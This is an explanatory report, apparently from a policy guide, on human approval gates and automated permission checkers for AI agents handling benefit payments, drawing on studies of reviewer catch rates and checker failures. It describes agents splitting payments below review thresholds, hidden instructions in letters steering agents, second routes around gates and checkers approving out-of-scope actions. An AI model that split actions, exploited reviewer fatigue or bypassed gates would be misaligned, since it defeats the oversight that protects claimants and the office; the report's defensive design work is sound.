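Payment schemes show that signed permissions can work, but Loosemore does not know whether they will work for benefits. They will probably be of limited use for awards. A purchase needs only the shopper's agreement, but an award depends on the facts and the law, and a claimant's agreement cannot correct a wrong award. She can confirm when her son left. It would be unfair to ask her to confirm that £160 is the correct debt, and worse to hold her responsible for the office's mistake because she clicked "yes". Her agreement is enough for the choice of bank account, because she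 decides where the money goes.

### Thresholds and split payments

The benefits office sends every back payment to a reviewer, but it may later want to release small ones without review. If it set the threshold for review at £500, an agent acting on a hidden instruction could release 19 payments of £490, totalling £9,310, without anyone looking at them.

This can happen without an attacker. If the payment system refuses £980 because nobody has authorised it, an agent trying to finish its task may submit two payments of £490 instead. The agent may also pay several weeks of arrears one week at a time because the letter listed them that way.

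Suppose the office therefore also limits the total paid without review to £500 per case over 30 days, £500 per bank account over 30 days and £3,000 per day across all cases. Any payment that would take a total above its limit goes to a reviewer.

| How someone arranges the 19 payments | Limit that stops them | Paid without review |
|---|---|---|
| One case, alternating between two accounts | Per case | £490 |
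| 19 cases, all paying into one account | Per account | £490 |
| 19 cases and 19 accounts, on one day | Per day | £2,940 |

Each limit covers a gap in the others. Limits per account are especially weak on their own, because every new account brings a new allowance. Dakota, which supplies payment software for agents, addresses this problem. According to its documentation, a customer can add a payee to an agent's list only if there is also a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments across all payees.

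As the last row of the table shows, someone with 19 accounts could still send six payments a day and finish on the fourth day. A weekly limit would slow this down, but no set of limits will stop a fraud small enough to stay within them, so the office should still check a random sample of the payments below the threshold.

Card payments have used combined limits for years. *Article 16 Low-value transactions*, from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, lets a payment company skip the full identity check for an online payment of up to £25 if the customer's earlier unchecked payments total no more than £85 or number no more than five. Read literally, the £85 limit excludes the new payment, so the total could reach £110 before a check. AP2 has a better rule, which adds the new payment before comparing the total with the budget.

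In the card rules, the count restarts after each full check. This works for one customer's card, but not in an office where reviewers authorise payments all day, because a daily total that reset at each authorisation would almost never reach its limit. The office should count over a fixed period instead.

The software also has to count each payment towards the total as soon as it lets the payment through. If it waits until the bank confirms, 19 requests could arrive in the same second, each be checked against a total of zero, and all pass.

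### Silence, refusal, absence and urgency

When nobody responds to a proposal, the usual rule is that the action does not run. A gate that opens automatically after an hour only delays the action. But refusing by default protects the organisation better than the claimant.

If nobody answers a proposal to lower a claimant's award from £210 to £170 a week, she keeps receiving £210. She has enough to live on for now, although each week of delay may add £40 to what she has to repay. The office could reasonably decide not to recover any overpayment caused by its own delay. A proposal to pay her £480 is more urgent, because she may be unable to buy food until someone answers it. Payments should therefore have shorter deadlines than cuts, perhaps four hours instead of three days. When a deadline passes, the software should send the proposal to another reviewer rather than discard it.

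Queues can also grow when every reviewer is at work. If the agent makes 300 proposals a day and the reviewers deal with 250, the backlog after ten working days is 500, and each new proposal waits two days. If the software discarded proposals after 24 hours, claimants would lose payments because the office was short of staff. The office should slow the agent down or add reviewers long before that.

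Spending limits can cause the same harm. According to Dakota's documentation, an agent may schedule a payment for next week that exceeds the budget, and nobody will know until the due date. The software then refuses the payment and the payee gets nothing. Dakota tells customers to check the remaining budget before they schedule a payment. The office's software should make this check itself and alert a caseworker straight away if the payment would exceed it.

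**Refusal.** A reviewer who refuses should give a reason, and the case should go to a caseworker. The agent should not be able to propose the same action again, or it could keep rewording the proposal until a tired reviewer accepts it. The EU payment rule has a comparable limit, blocking a customer after at most five consecutive failed attempts. Refusing the proposal does not settle the claim. If Khan refuses the £480 because the dates are unclear, the claimant may still be owed something, and someone has to find out how much. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to prioritise examining refused actions, since these may be the first sign that something is wrong with the agent.

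The office should name deputies in advance to cover for absent reviewers, and give them the same training and authority. The software chooses who reviews each proposal, because an agent that could choose might learn which reviewer refuses least. Lending a login to a colleague defeats the purpose of naming the reviewer. The queue may also fail. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), from the government of New South Wales, tells agencies to make sure they can take manual control during an outage. For the benefits office, this means two caseworkers can still make a payment by hand when the software is down.

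Suppose that at 16:30 on a Friday, the claimant who lost her job writes that she has no food for the weekend. Khan has gone home, so the £480 hardship payment would normally wait until Monday. The agent can mark the proposal as urgent to move it up the queue, but the proposal must still pass through the gate, because anyone can write "urgent" in a letter.

The best solution is to have an officer on call to authorise payments in the evening and at weekends. If the office cannot afford one, a fixed-rule program could advance £100 of the £480 into the account on file, once per case in any 30 days, and a reviewer could check it on Monday. If one advance in a hundred were wrong and the office never recovered the money, the average loss would be £1 per advance. Fraudsters would probably target these advances, but even if one in ten were wrong, the average loss would be only £10, and a limit of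 20 advances a day would cap the daily loss at £2,000. That seems an acceptable loss to keep people from going without food. In the EU, such an automatic payment would probably need a national law, which is another reason to prefer the officer on call.

### Signs of a bad gate

The most serious fault in a gate is a second route to the same action, which a diagram of the gate may not show. For example, an agent that cannot release a payment through the queue might still be able to upload a spreadsheet of payments through a feature added years ago for a different purpose. The office can test for this in a copy of its systems by switching off the releasing program and giving the agent's login to a skilled tester. If the tester can still get a payment out, payments can bypass the gate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly testing whether the agent itself can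 get round human approval.

It is also a bad sign if the reviewer sees only the agent's summary. If the agent has misread a date, its summary will repeat the mistake and the debt will look correct. A hidden instruction in a letter could also make the agent write a reassuring summary of a fraudulent payment. The screen should show the original letter beside the payee and amount, which should come directly from the proposal that the releasing program will execute. Reviewers may still miss an error when they have this information.

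Finally, the reviewer may be unable to refuse in practice. She may be junior to the manager who wants the backlog cleared, or her targets may count only the cases she authorises. The software can also make refusing impractical. If authorising takes one click and refusing requires a ten-minute form, an officer with 90 seconds per case will authorise almost everything. The office can check for these problems by asking reviewers when they last refused a proposal and what happened to them afterwards.

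## Whether human reviewers catch wrong actions

The calculation for a gate on overpayment debts assumed that reviewers catch 60% of the agent's errors. In experiments, people who checked an agent's work caught from about 5% to about 76% of the errors. The rate seems to depend mainly on how rare the errors are, how long the person has been approving actions and what is on the screen.

### One dangerous command in a long session

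The lowest figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and can ask its user to approve each command before running it. For the study, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

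Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Tiredness or habit may explain the drop, but so may the mix of testers. Someone who approves everything at a glance gets through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads each one, so the testers who got that far probably included more people who were careless from the start.

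Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% is weak evidence about whether users catch wrong actions, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than because they found a mistake. Still, a plan is easier to judge than a single command because it includes the purpose, which is some reason to have a reviewer authorise the award change, the debt and the letter together.

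A benefits office should be careful about applying these results to caseworkers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it was replacing the prompts with an automated permission checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little at stake, because they were working on somebody else's invented project, and each prompt interrupted the task they were trying to finish. A reviewer such as Amina Khan would probably do better, because she is paid to review, signs each authorisation in her own name and knows that a claimant's rent may depend on it.

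However, the planted command was obviously dangerous, whereas a debt of £320 that should have been £149 looks like any other debt, and Khan can find the error only by going back to the letter. The office therefore cannot use the study to estimate what share of errors its own reviewers will catch, and it should measure that share before relying on the 60%. The study is still good evidence that people can approve an obviously bad action when nearly everything else they see is fine.

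Other research suggests that habit plays a part. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by agents commented 28% less as they approved more. If they had only learned that the agent was good, they would have approved more but looked just as closely. Some of the reduced effort may still have been sensible. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

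Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how long people stay alert after seeing an agent fail. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent writing the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed a check, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the check. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The last result comes from only six people, so the rate is imprecise, but people may relax again after a single correct result. In an office where 1% of debts are wrong, a reviewer would see about 99 correct ones, on average, between errors.

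### What the reviewer sees

Some wrong actions look harmless when the screen describes only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

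Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Contents | Unsafe actions approved | Proper actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The same, with the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
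| Full log | The exact action, the user's original instructions and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their joint effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. After adjustment, volunteers' approval rate for unsafe actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The consequence screen may therefore be no safer than the log, although it was probably a few seconds faster.

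Hossain and colleagues built the consequence screen on four principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original instructions word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember them.
- **Bind the review to the exact action.** The details come from the software that recorded the tool call, not from the agent's description, and any later change needs a fresh check.
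- **Compose the consequence.** One statement combines the proposed action with the earlier steps that matter.
- **Keep every claim checkable.** The statement links to its evidence, and missing evidence appears as missing.

For the claimant whose son moved out, the statement could read: "This demands £160 from the claimant, because the agent read '03/06' in her letter as 3 June." Khan could open the letter from the same line. If the agent had misread the date as 6 March, the statement would show Khan the mistake, but a screen that gave only the amount would not. Khan's screen should not label a debt as correct, just as the experimental screen never labelled an action as a violation.

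The consequence screen did not help volunteers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 with the consequence screen, the same number as with the log. The two fuller screens were also much more tiring, scoring 44 and 43 on a workload questionnaire, compared with 27 for the plain prompt. Sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment does not show whether people would stay as careful all day.

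The volunteers also saw far more bad actions than a caseworker would. They refused 45% of unsafe actions with the plain prompt, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The people and tasks differed too, so the rarity of dangerous commands may explain only part of the gap. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

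Wrong refusals also matter more when wrong actions are rare. Suppose the office's reviewers handle 2,000 actions a day, of which 20 are wrong, and perform like the volunteers with the consequence screen. They would stop about 15 of the wrong actions and about 280 proper ones. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer of both, because they would expect most proposals to be right.

### Feeling sure and being right

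A more detailed screen can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Each employee used an ordinary display of the agent's steps for half the questions and a new screen for the other half. The new screen also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with a green tick beside each requirement the agent had supposedly met.

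Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new screen, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. They found errors faster with the new screen, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

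The ticks may be part of the cause, because they were based on the agent's reasoning. If the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the screen showed a tick beside it. A benefits office should show a tick beside "date checked" only if something other than the agent has checked the date.

Dissanayake and colleagues found the same overconfidence. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. Asking reviewers how sure they are will therefore not help the office find its bad authorisations.

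Recording whether reviewers did some checking is not enough either. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required check, but in 23 of them the extra check was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent whether its code was right. In 40 cases they tested a specific risk, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants then recognised the defect in 30 of them and fixed it in 26. An instruction to work out the leaving date from the letter would probably help Khan much more than an instruction to "check the case".

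### Officials and algorithmic advice

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed research on public officials who took advice from software before AI agents existed, and found little reason to trust human oversight as a safeguard. Police followed an algorithm's wrong advice even when they were supposed to be overseeing it. American judges often overrode algorithmic advice, but their decisions were usually worse when they did. Green argues that officials with more discretion may only add their own inconsistency and bias.

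Reviewers can trust advice too little as well as too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In a benefits office, a reviewer who ignores a correct proposal may withhold money that a claimant is owed.

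Some evidence also suggests that officials can tell when software is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied workers who screened calls to a child-protection hotline using a risk score. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. These workers could compare the score with the caller's account, but a reviewer who has only an agent's summary has no separate account to compare it with.

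Earlier studies cited in the same work found that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability. As Green rightly argues, a rule requiring a human reviewer protects nobody by itself. But an office controls most of the conditions that seem to matter, so a poor result in one setting does not justify abandoning human review everywhere.

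### Two bank errors that passed several people

Banks have more experience with maker-checker than almost anyone, but their reviewers still miss very large errors. In August 2020, Citibank, which was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay the lenders some interest and move the principal to an internal account. Instead, it sent the lenders about $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

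Three people had approved the transfer: a maker who entered it, a checker who verified it and an approver who did a final review. None of them noticed the error, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*. The law firm Cadwalader explains that the bank's software sent every payment outside the bank unless someone overrode that setting. The staff had entered the internal account in a field marked "PRINCIPAL". According to another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, they also needed to select two other fields, "FRONT" and "FUND".

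The three reviews were not independent, because anyone who misunderstood those fields would think the screen was correct. A line reading "about $900 million will leave the bank today" would probably have helped more than another approver.

Citibank noticed the accidental transfer the next day, but some lenders kept about $500 million. A court ruled in the lenders' favour in February 2021, and an appeal court did not overturn that decision until September 2022, according to the National Law Review's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* (2022).

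In April 2024, the same banking group credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025) reported that a payments employee and a second worker missed the error, and that a third employee found it 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit. No money left the bank. According to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped a payment of this size from going through.

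A limit on the amount, like the £400 limit on debts in the benefits office's policy, would automatically block an entry for an extra $81 trillion, so reviewers should not need to catch it. Limits would have helped less with Revlon, where the principal was the correct figure for the loan and only its destination was wrong.

These two cases can't be used to estimate how often bank reviewers fail, because the news rarely covers the bad payments that reviewers stop. CBS News reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before, but those figures leave out errors that staff corrected before they counted as near misses.

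### How many reviewers the office needs

Suppose the benefits office grows until its agents propose 2,000 gated actions a day. At 33 seconds each, as with the consequence screen, reviewing them would take about 18 hours. Three reviewers with six productive hours each could just manage this, but only if none of them were ill or on holiday.

Each reviewer would decide about 670 actions a day and would reach the fiftieth action in less than half an hour. The 33-second figure comes from short, invented scenarios, and volunteers who took about that long still approved a quarter of the unsafe actions. If each review took five minutes, the office would need 167 hours of review a day, or 28 reviewers. A more realistic mix might be 1,600 simple changes at 33 seconds each and 400 difficult letters at five minutes each, which would take 48 hours, or eight reviewers.

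The catch rate matters as much as the number of staff. In the earlier sum for a gate on debts, reviewers who caught 60% of errors saved £12 per review, at a cost of £4. If they catch only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, the saving drops to

0.01 × 0.136 × £2,000 = **£2.72**

which is less than the £4 cost. Over 10,000 debts, the office would spend £40,000 to stop about 14 of the 100 errors and save about £27,000.

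This comparison is slightly unfair to hasty reviewers, because the £4 cost assumes a five-minute review. A 33-second review costs about 28p in wages, or about £1.78 with the same 50p for delay and £1 for wrong refusals. At that cost, even a catch rate of 13.6% would leave the office 94p better off per debt. At a catch rate of 5%, the gate would lose money again, because it would save only £1 per debt.

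But a careful review that catches 60% of errors leaves the office £8 better off. Rushing reviewers would save the office about £2.20 on each review but lose it more than £9 in additional missed errors. Cutting the time for each review therefore usually loses more money than it saves. If money is short, the office should reduce the number of actions that need a review.

### Whether human review is affordable

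Will reports that Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture called a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts and would instead rely partly on continuous monitoring of networks and tools.

Network monitoring may catch an intruder or an agent that connects to the wrong system. It won't catch a debt based on a misread date in a letter, because the right agent raises the debt through the proper channel and nothing on the network looks unusual. To catch this kind of error, someone has to compare the debt with the letter, at least in a sample of cases.

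*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view. This guidance for public benefits, from the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights group, recommends that people oversee a system from planning and purchase until the agency retires it, with benefit recipients involved throughout. It also recommends that staff numbers rise with the number of automated decisions. It advises agencies to count these costs before adopting a system, and to be "extremely cautious" if they cannot sustain the oversight.

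They also suggest that an agency consider presuming in the claimant's favour when it cannot review a decision in time. For a proposed debt, this matches the usual rule that an action does not run without authorisation. A back payment, however, would go out without authorisation, and the office would need to limit the amount because a fraudster could profit from any backlog.

Whether review is affordable depends on what the office compares it with. If a caseworker without an agent takes 20 minutes for each change of circumstances, 2,000 changes a day would need 111 caseworkers, so even 28 careful reviewers would be a large saving. Review becomes unaffordable when an organisation cuts its staff and counts the whole saving before paying for any checking. Rojas's department may well be in that position, but that is a reason to give agents less to do until the reviewers are in place.

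Large organisations also have to decide which department the reviewers should work in. Interviews in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) suggest that a separate governance unit could not keep up, because agents produce so many events and communication between departments is already too burdensome. Most interviewees thought the departments using the agents would have to take on much of the oversight. In the benefits office, the reviewers would therefore work in the changes team, since people there know the rules and can ask the caseworker about a letter.

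The workload may also grow because claimants have agents too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 instances from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other reputable sources blamed AI for more numerous or more complex requests to a public service. Nine of these concerned benefits and social protection. Some German social courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and attributed this largely to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

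Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused these increases, and demand for some of the services began to rise before ChatGPT existed. But with a 55% increase, the benefits office would need 43 reviewers instead of 28, even if the letters got no longer. The quickest ways to limit demand are fees and compulsory appointments, but these mostly deter people who are poor or ill. In many places it is also illegal to charge for a welfare application. The office could instead ask for the facts on a structured form, so that a reviewer can find the date her decision depends on without reading 40 pages.

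### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every request uses up. In Turan's model, sending more actions to a person improves oversight at first and then makes it worse, and an attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. These results come from a model, not from human reviewers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

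However, removing approval steps can let more overreach through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who approved an agent's actions one at a time with people who wrote standing rules for it. Among the first 94 participants in the analysis, the standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval, even though people who approved actions individually let through 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

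Ordinary users wrote those rules, and an office with a tested policy should do better. Still, the result suggests that removing a gate without replacing it is risky. The benefits office can safely remove a gate if it also removes the agent's permission, lowers the limit or has figures showing that errors are rare and easy to correct.

**Planted test cases.** The office can add invented errors to the queue, such as a debt with a misread date, and tell the reviewer immediately after her decision whether she caught the error. The releasing program must block these cases even if she approves them. In the closest available study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants then fixed 51.4% of silent defects, up from 27.8%. They targeted their checks better but did not check more often. Everyone received this feedback, so some of the improvement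 may have come from practice.

The office can also use planted cases to estimate the catch rate it needs for its calculations. Estimating a rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 90 planted cases. A reviewer who handles 72 cases a day, one in 50 of them planted, would see that many in about three months. Eight reviewers together would see that many in about eight working days, which would give a catch rate for the whole office. Some of the planted cases should be correct but unusual proposals, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses anything unusual would get a perfect score.

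**Time limits on shifts.** The evidence for time limits is weak, because tiredness may not explain the decline among Anthropic's testers and the study did not test whether a break helps. The office could start by having reviewers switch to other casework after 45 minutes and compare how many planted errors they catch early and late in each session. If there is no difference, it can lengthen the sessions.

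**Putting independent evidence on the screen** has the best support, because volunteers in the four-screen experiment approved far fewer unsafe actions when they had the original instructions and the full history. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend giving staff the raw information as well as the system's interpretation. They also cite research in which wrong advice swayed people less if they had already made their own judgement.

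The benefits office could apply both ideas to dates. Khan would read the letter and type in the date the son left before the screen showed the agent's answer. If the two dates differed, the software would hold the debt and send the case to a caseworker. This might add half a minute, but Khan could not authorise the debt without looking at the letter. The check would fail only if she misread the date the same way the agent did, which is unlikely for an error as odd as a debt starting in March.

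Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to have the time and authority to overturn a decision, and not to be rewarded for speed. They also want managers to investigate if staff suddenly start overruling the system less often. The support for these measures comes mostly from older research on accountability, not from experiments with agents. Accountability can also make reviewers too cautious, as with American certifying officers, who may have to repay an improper payment but owe nothing for a late one.

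The office should therefore hold reviewers to account for wrong refusals as well as wrong authorisations. It should also count the hours they spend reviewing as work in its own right. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly recommends that studies of software developers' productivity with agents include the effort of supervising those agents.

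## Automated permission checkers beside or instead of a reviewer

The benefits office may struggle to hire enough careful reviewers, so it could also use an automated permission checker. This is a separate program, usually a language model, that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. A checker isn't subject to fatigue, and in Anthropic's study of approval prompts, the checker's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted.

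### How a checker decides

Suppose the agent proposes the £160 debt for the claimant whose son moved out. Before running the call, the surrounding software sends the checker the caseworker's request, the agent's earlier tool calls and the proposed call, including the exact case number and amount. The software runs the call if the checker returns "allow". If it returns "block", the agent receives a notice and can try something else.

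Suppliers differ on what else the checker should read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that its checker never receives the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive but wrong one could sway it. Nor does it receive the results of tool calls, because these may contain hidden instructions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the checker in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does receive tool results and can look up missing facts. The benefits office would also have to give its checker this access, because the checker must read the claimant's letter to tell whether it supports the debt. But the letter may then mislead the checker as well as the agent, so the checker's approval should not be enough to release a payment.

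Claude Code's checker works in two stages. The first answers quickly and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower second stage, in which the model reasons before answering. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, adding the second stage cut the false-block rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

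### Fixed rules and models

A checker can also consist of fixed rules, like the office's policy engine. A rule can test a stated condition, such as whether a debt is below £400, but it can't work out whether "he's mostly at his girlfriend's now" means that the son has moved out. A model can try to judge this, and whether an action fits what the caseworker wanted, but it may give a different answer the next time.

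The fixed rules should run first, so that the model cannot override them. Claude Code applies its users' rules, which can block an action or require asking a person, before the checker evaluates the action. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a similar order, in which ordinary code compares the proposed call with earlier results and a model then judges it against the policy and the conversation.

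Rules can also be wrong. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into rules. One of these rules would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in recorded runs that had gone well without it. The developers found this by testing the rule on those runs. The benefits office can test each new rule on last year's correct cases before switching it on.

### Evidence that checkers work

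Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most of the human testers approved. OpenAI reports that its own checker refused 90.3% of invented actions that went too far and approved 99.1% of real requests from the company's staff (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own approval method, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also don't measure how common harm is in unflagged sessions.

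Both companies sell these products, but neither recommends relying on the checker alone. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues write that their checker "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

### Evidence that they fail

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as deleting old files and cancelling computing jobs. Each task had set limits on what the agent was allowed to change, but the request often did not state all of them. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files but did not say that it should delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

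The three checkers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% to 37% of the proper ones, so there was no clear sign that they could tell the two apart.

Much of the problem was that the requests were incomplete. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checkers could only guess at them. Replacing the checker's model with a stronger one did not help Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer.

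Yang and colleagues then added a short statement of the missing rules to each request and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Out-of-scope actions approved: rules stated | Proper actions blocked: original request | Proper actions blocked: rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
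| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ from the earlier ones because the models did not always give the same answers. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of the same 24 actions in the first run and 16 in this one.

Stating the rules helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

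A real office should expect a smaller improvement. The tasks were ambiguous on purpose, and the added rules were complete because they came from the answer key. Rules that a benefits manager writes will have gaps.

Examples may help to close those gaps. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) gave checkers a one-sentence definition of each rule, then added examples of what the rule did and did not cover. With the examples, the best-studied model caught 98.2% of hazards, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. The test cases were invented, and Beno's company sells an approval product, but the result fits the other study. For the benefits office, a useful example might read: "A letter saying that a son has left permits a change to his mother's award, but not to the son's own claim."

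### Why a wrong case number looks normal

The good and bad results mostly come from different kinds of error. A command that wipes a live database looks dangerous whoever asked for it, but a checker can't distinguish a change to the wrong person's record from a change to the right one unless it has been told which record the agent was supposed to change.

Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, tested ten models as agents on pairs of requests that were identical except for whether somebody had authorised them. The models handled both requests in a pair correctly only 5.8% of the time when they had no information about authority, and 49% of the time when they had it. Even with that information, they failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests. Siu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model should check authorisation.

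Suppose the benefits office lifted its ban on agents changing bank accounts and relied on a checker instead. The claimants in cases 4471 and 4417 both report new accounts on the same day, and a caseworker tells the agent to enter that day's new account details. The agent mixes up the case numbers and proposes to put the first claimant's account on the second claimant's record. The case and the account both exist and the caseworker asked for account changes, so a checker would probably allow the change, and the second claimant's money would go to the first claimant.

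The office could add a written rule that the agent may enter an account only on the case of the claimant who confirmed it through the identity check. A checker with access to the confirmation could then detect the mismatch. But once the condition is this precise, a fixed rule can compare the two case numbers instead. The same is true of many of the rules that Yang and colleagues added, which named a permitted owner or component. Their experiment therefore supports using a policy engine as much as it supports improving the checker. Neither would detect that a fraudster had passed the identity check, so the office should keep its ban.

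### What the checker needs to see

A written rule helps little if the checker cannot see the facts needed to apply it. For example, a command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, not who owns it. Even when given the rules, the models Yang and colleagues tested on a common procedure missed 60% of the wrong cancellations. They missed 4% when they could also read the results of the agent's earlier searches, which showed who owned each job.

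In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) found a similar result for health records. Ghafouri planted one error, such as a wrong patient or a tenfold dose, in each of 416 copies of correct runs. Models raised false alarms on more than half of the correct runs when they saw only the agent's final answer, but on about 7% when they saw the agent's actions and the record system's actual responses. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the results overall. The benefits office should therefore give its checker the letter and the relevant parts of the case file, but not the agent's account of them.

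Showing the checker what an action would do may work better still. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran each command in an isolated copy of the system and gave the checker a report of the effects. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% under six existing systems. For an address update, such a report would show whether the action would also change the claimant's award.

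The office must also decide what happens when the checker finds that an action is outside the rules but minor. Codex's checker rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. By the same reasoning, a checker could approve adding a £15 debt to the wrong claimant's record. The office should have ordinary software block any action that the checker rates as unauthorised, however minor.

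### A monitor that tracks where data came from

Some violations become visible only over several steps, as when an agent tried to send raw invoices to an auditor. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for such cases that records every tool call and tracks which data went into each file, without relying on the agent's description. A file made from raw invoices stays marked as containing them, whatever its name. Before each consequential action, the monitor compares the action's likely effect with the user's written restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

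The monitor raised an alert at 107 (89.2%) of the 120 points where the next action would have broken the user's instructions. It missed seven and returned "unknown" at the other six. It also raised five false alerts at 120 other points where the action was proper.

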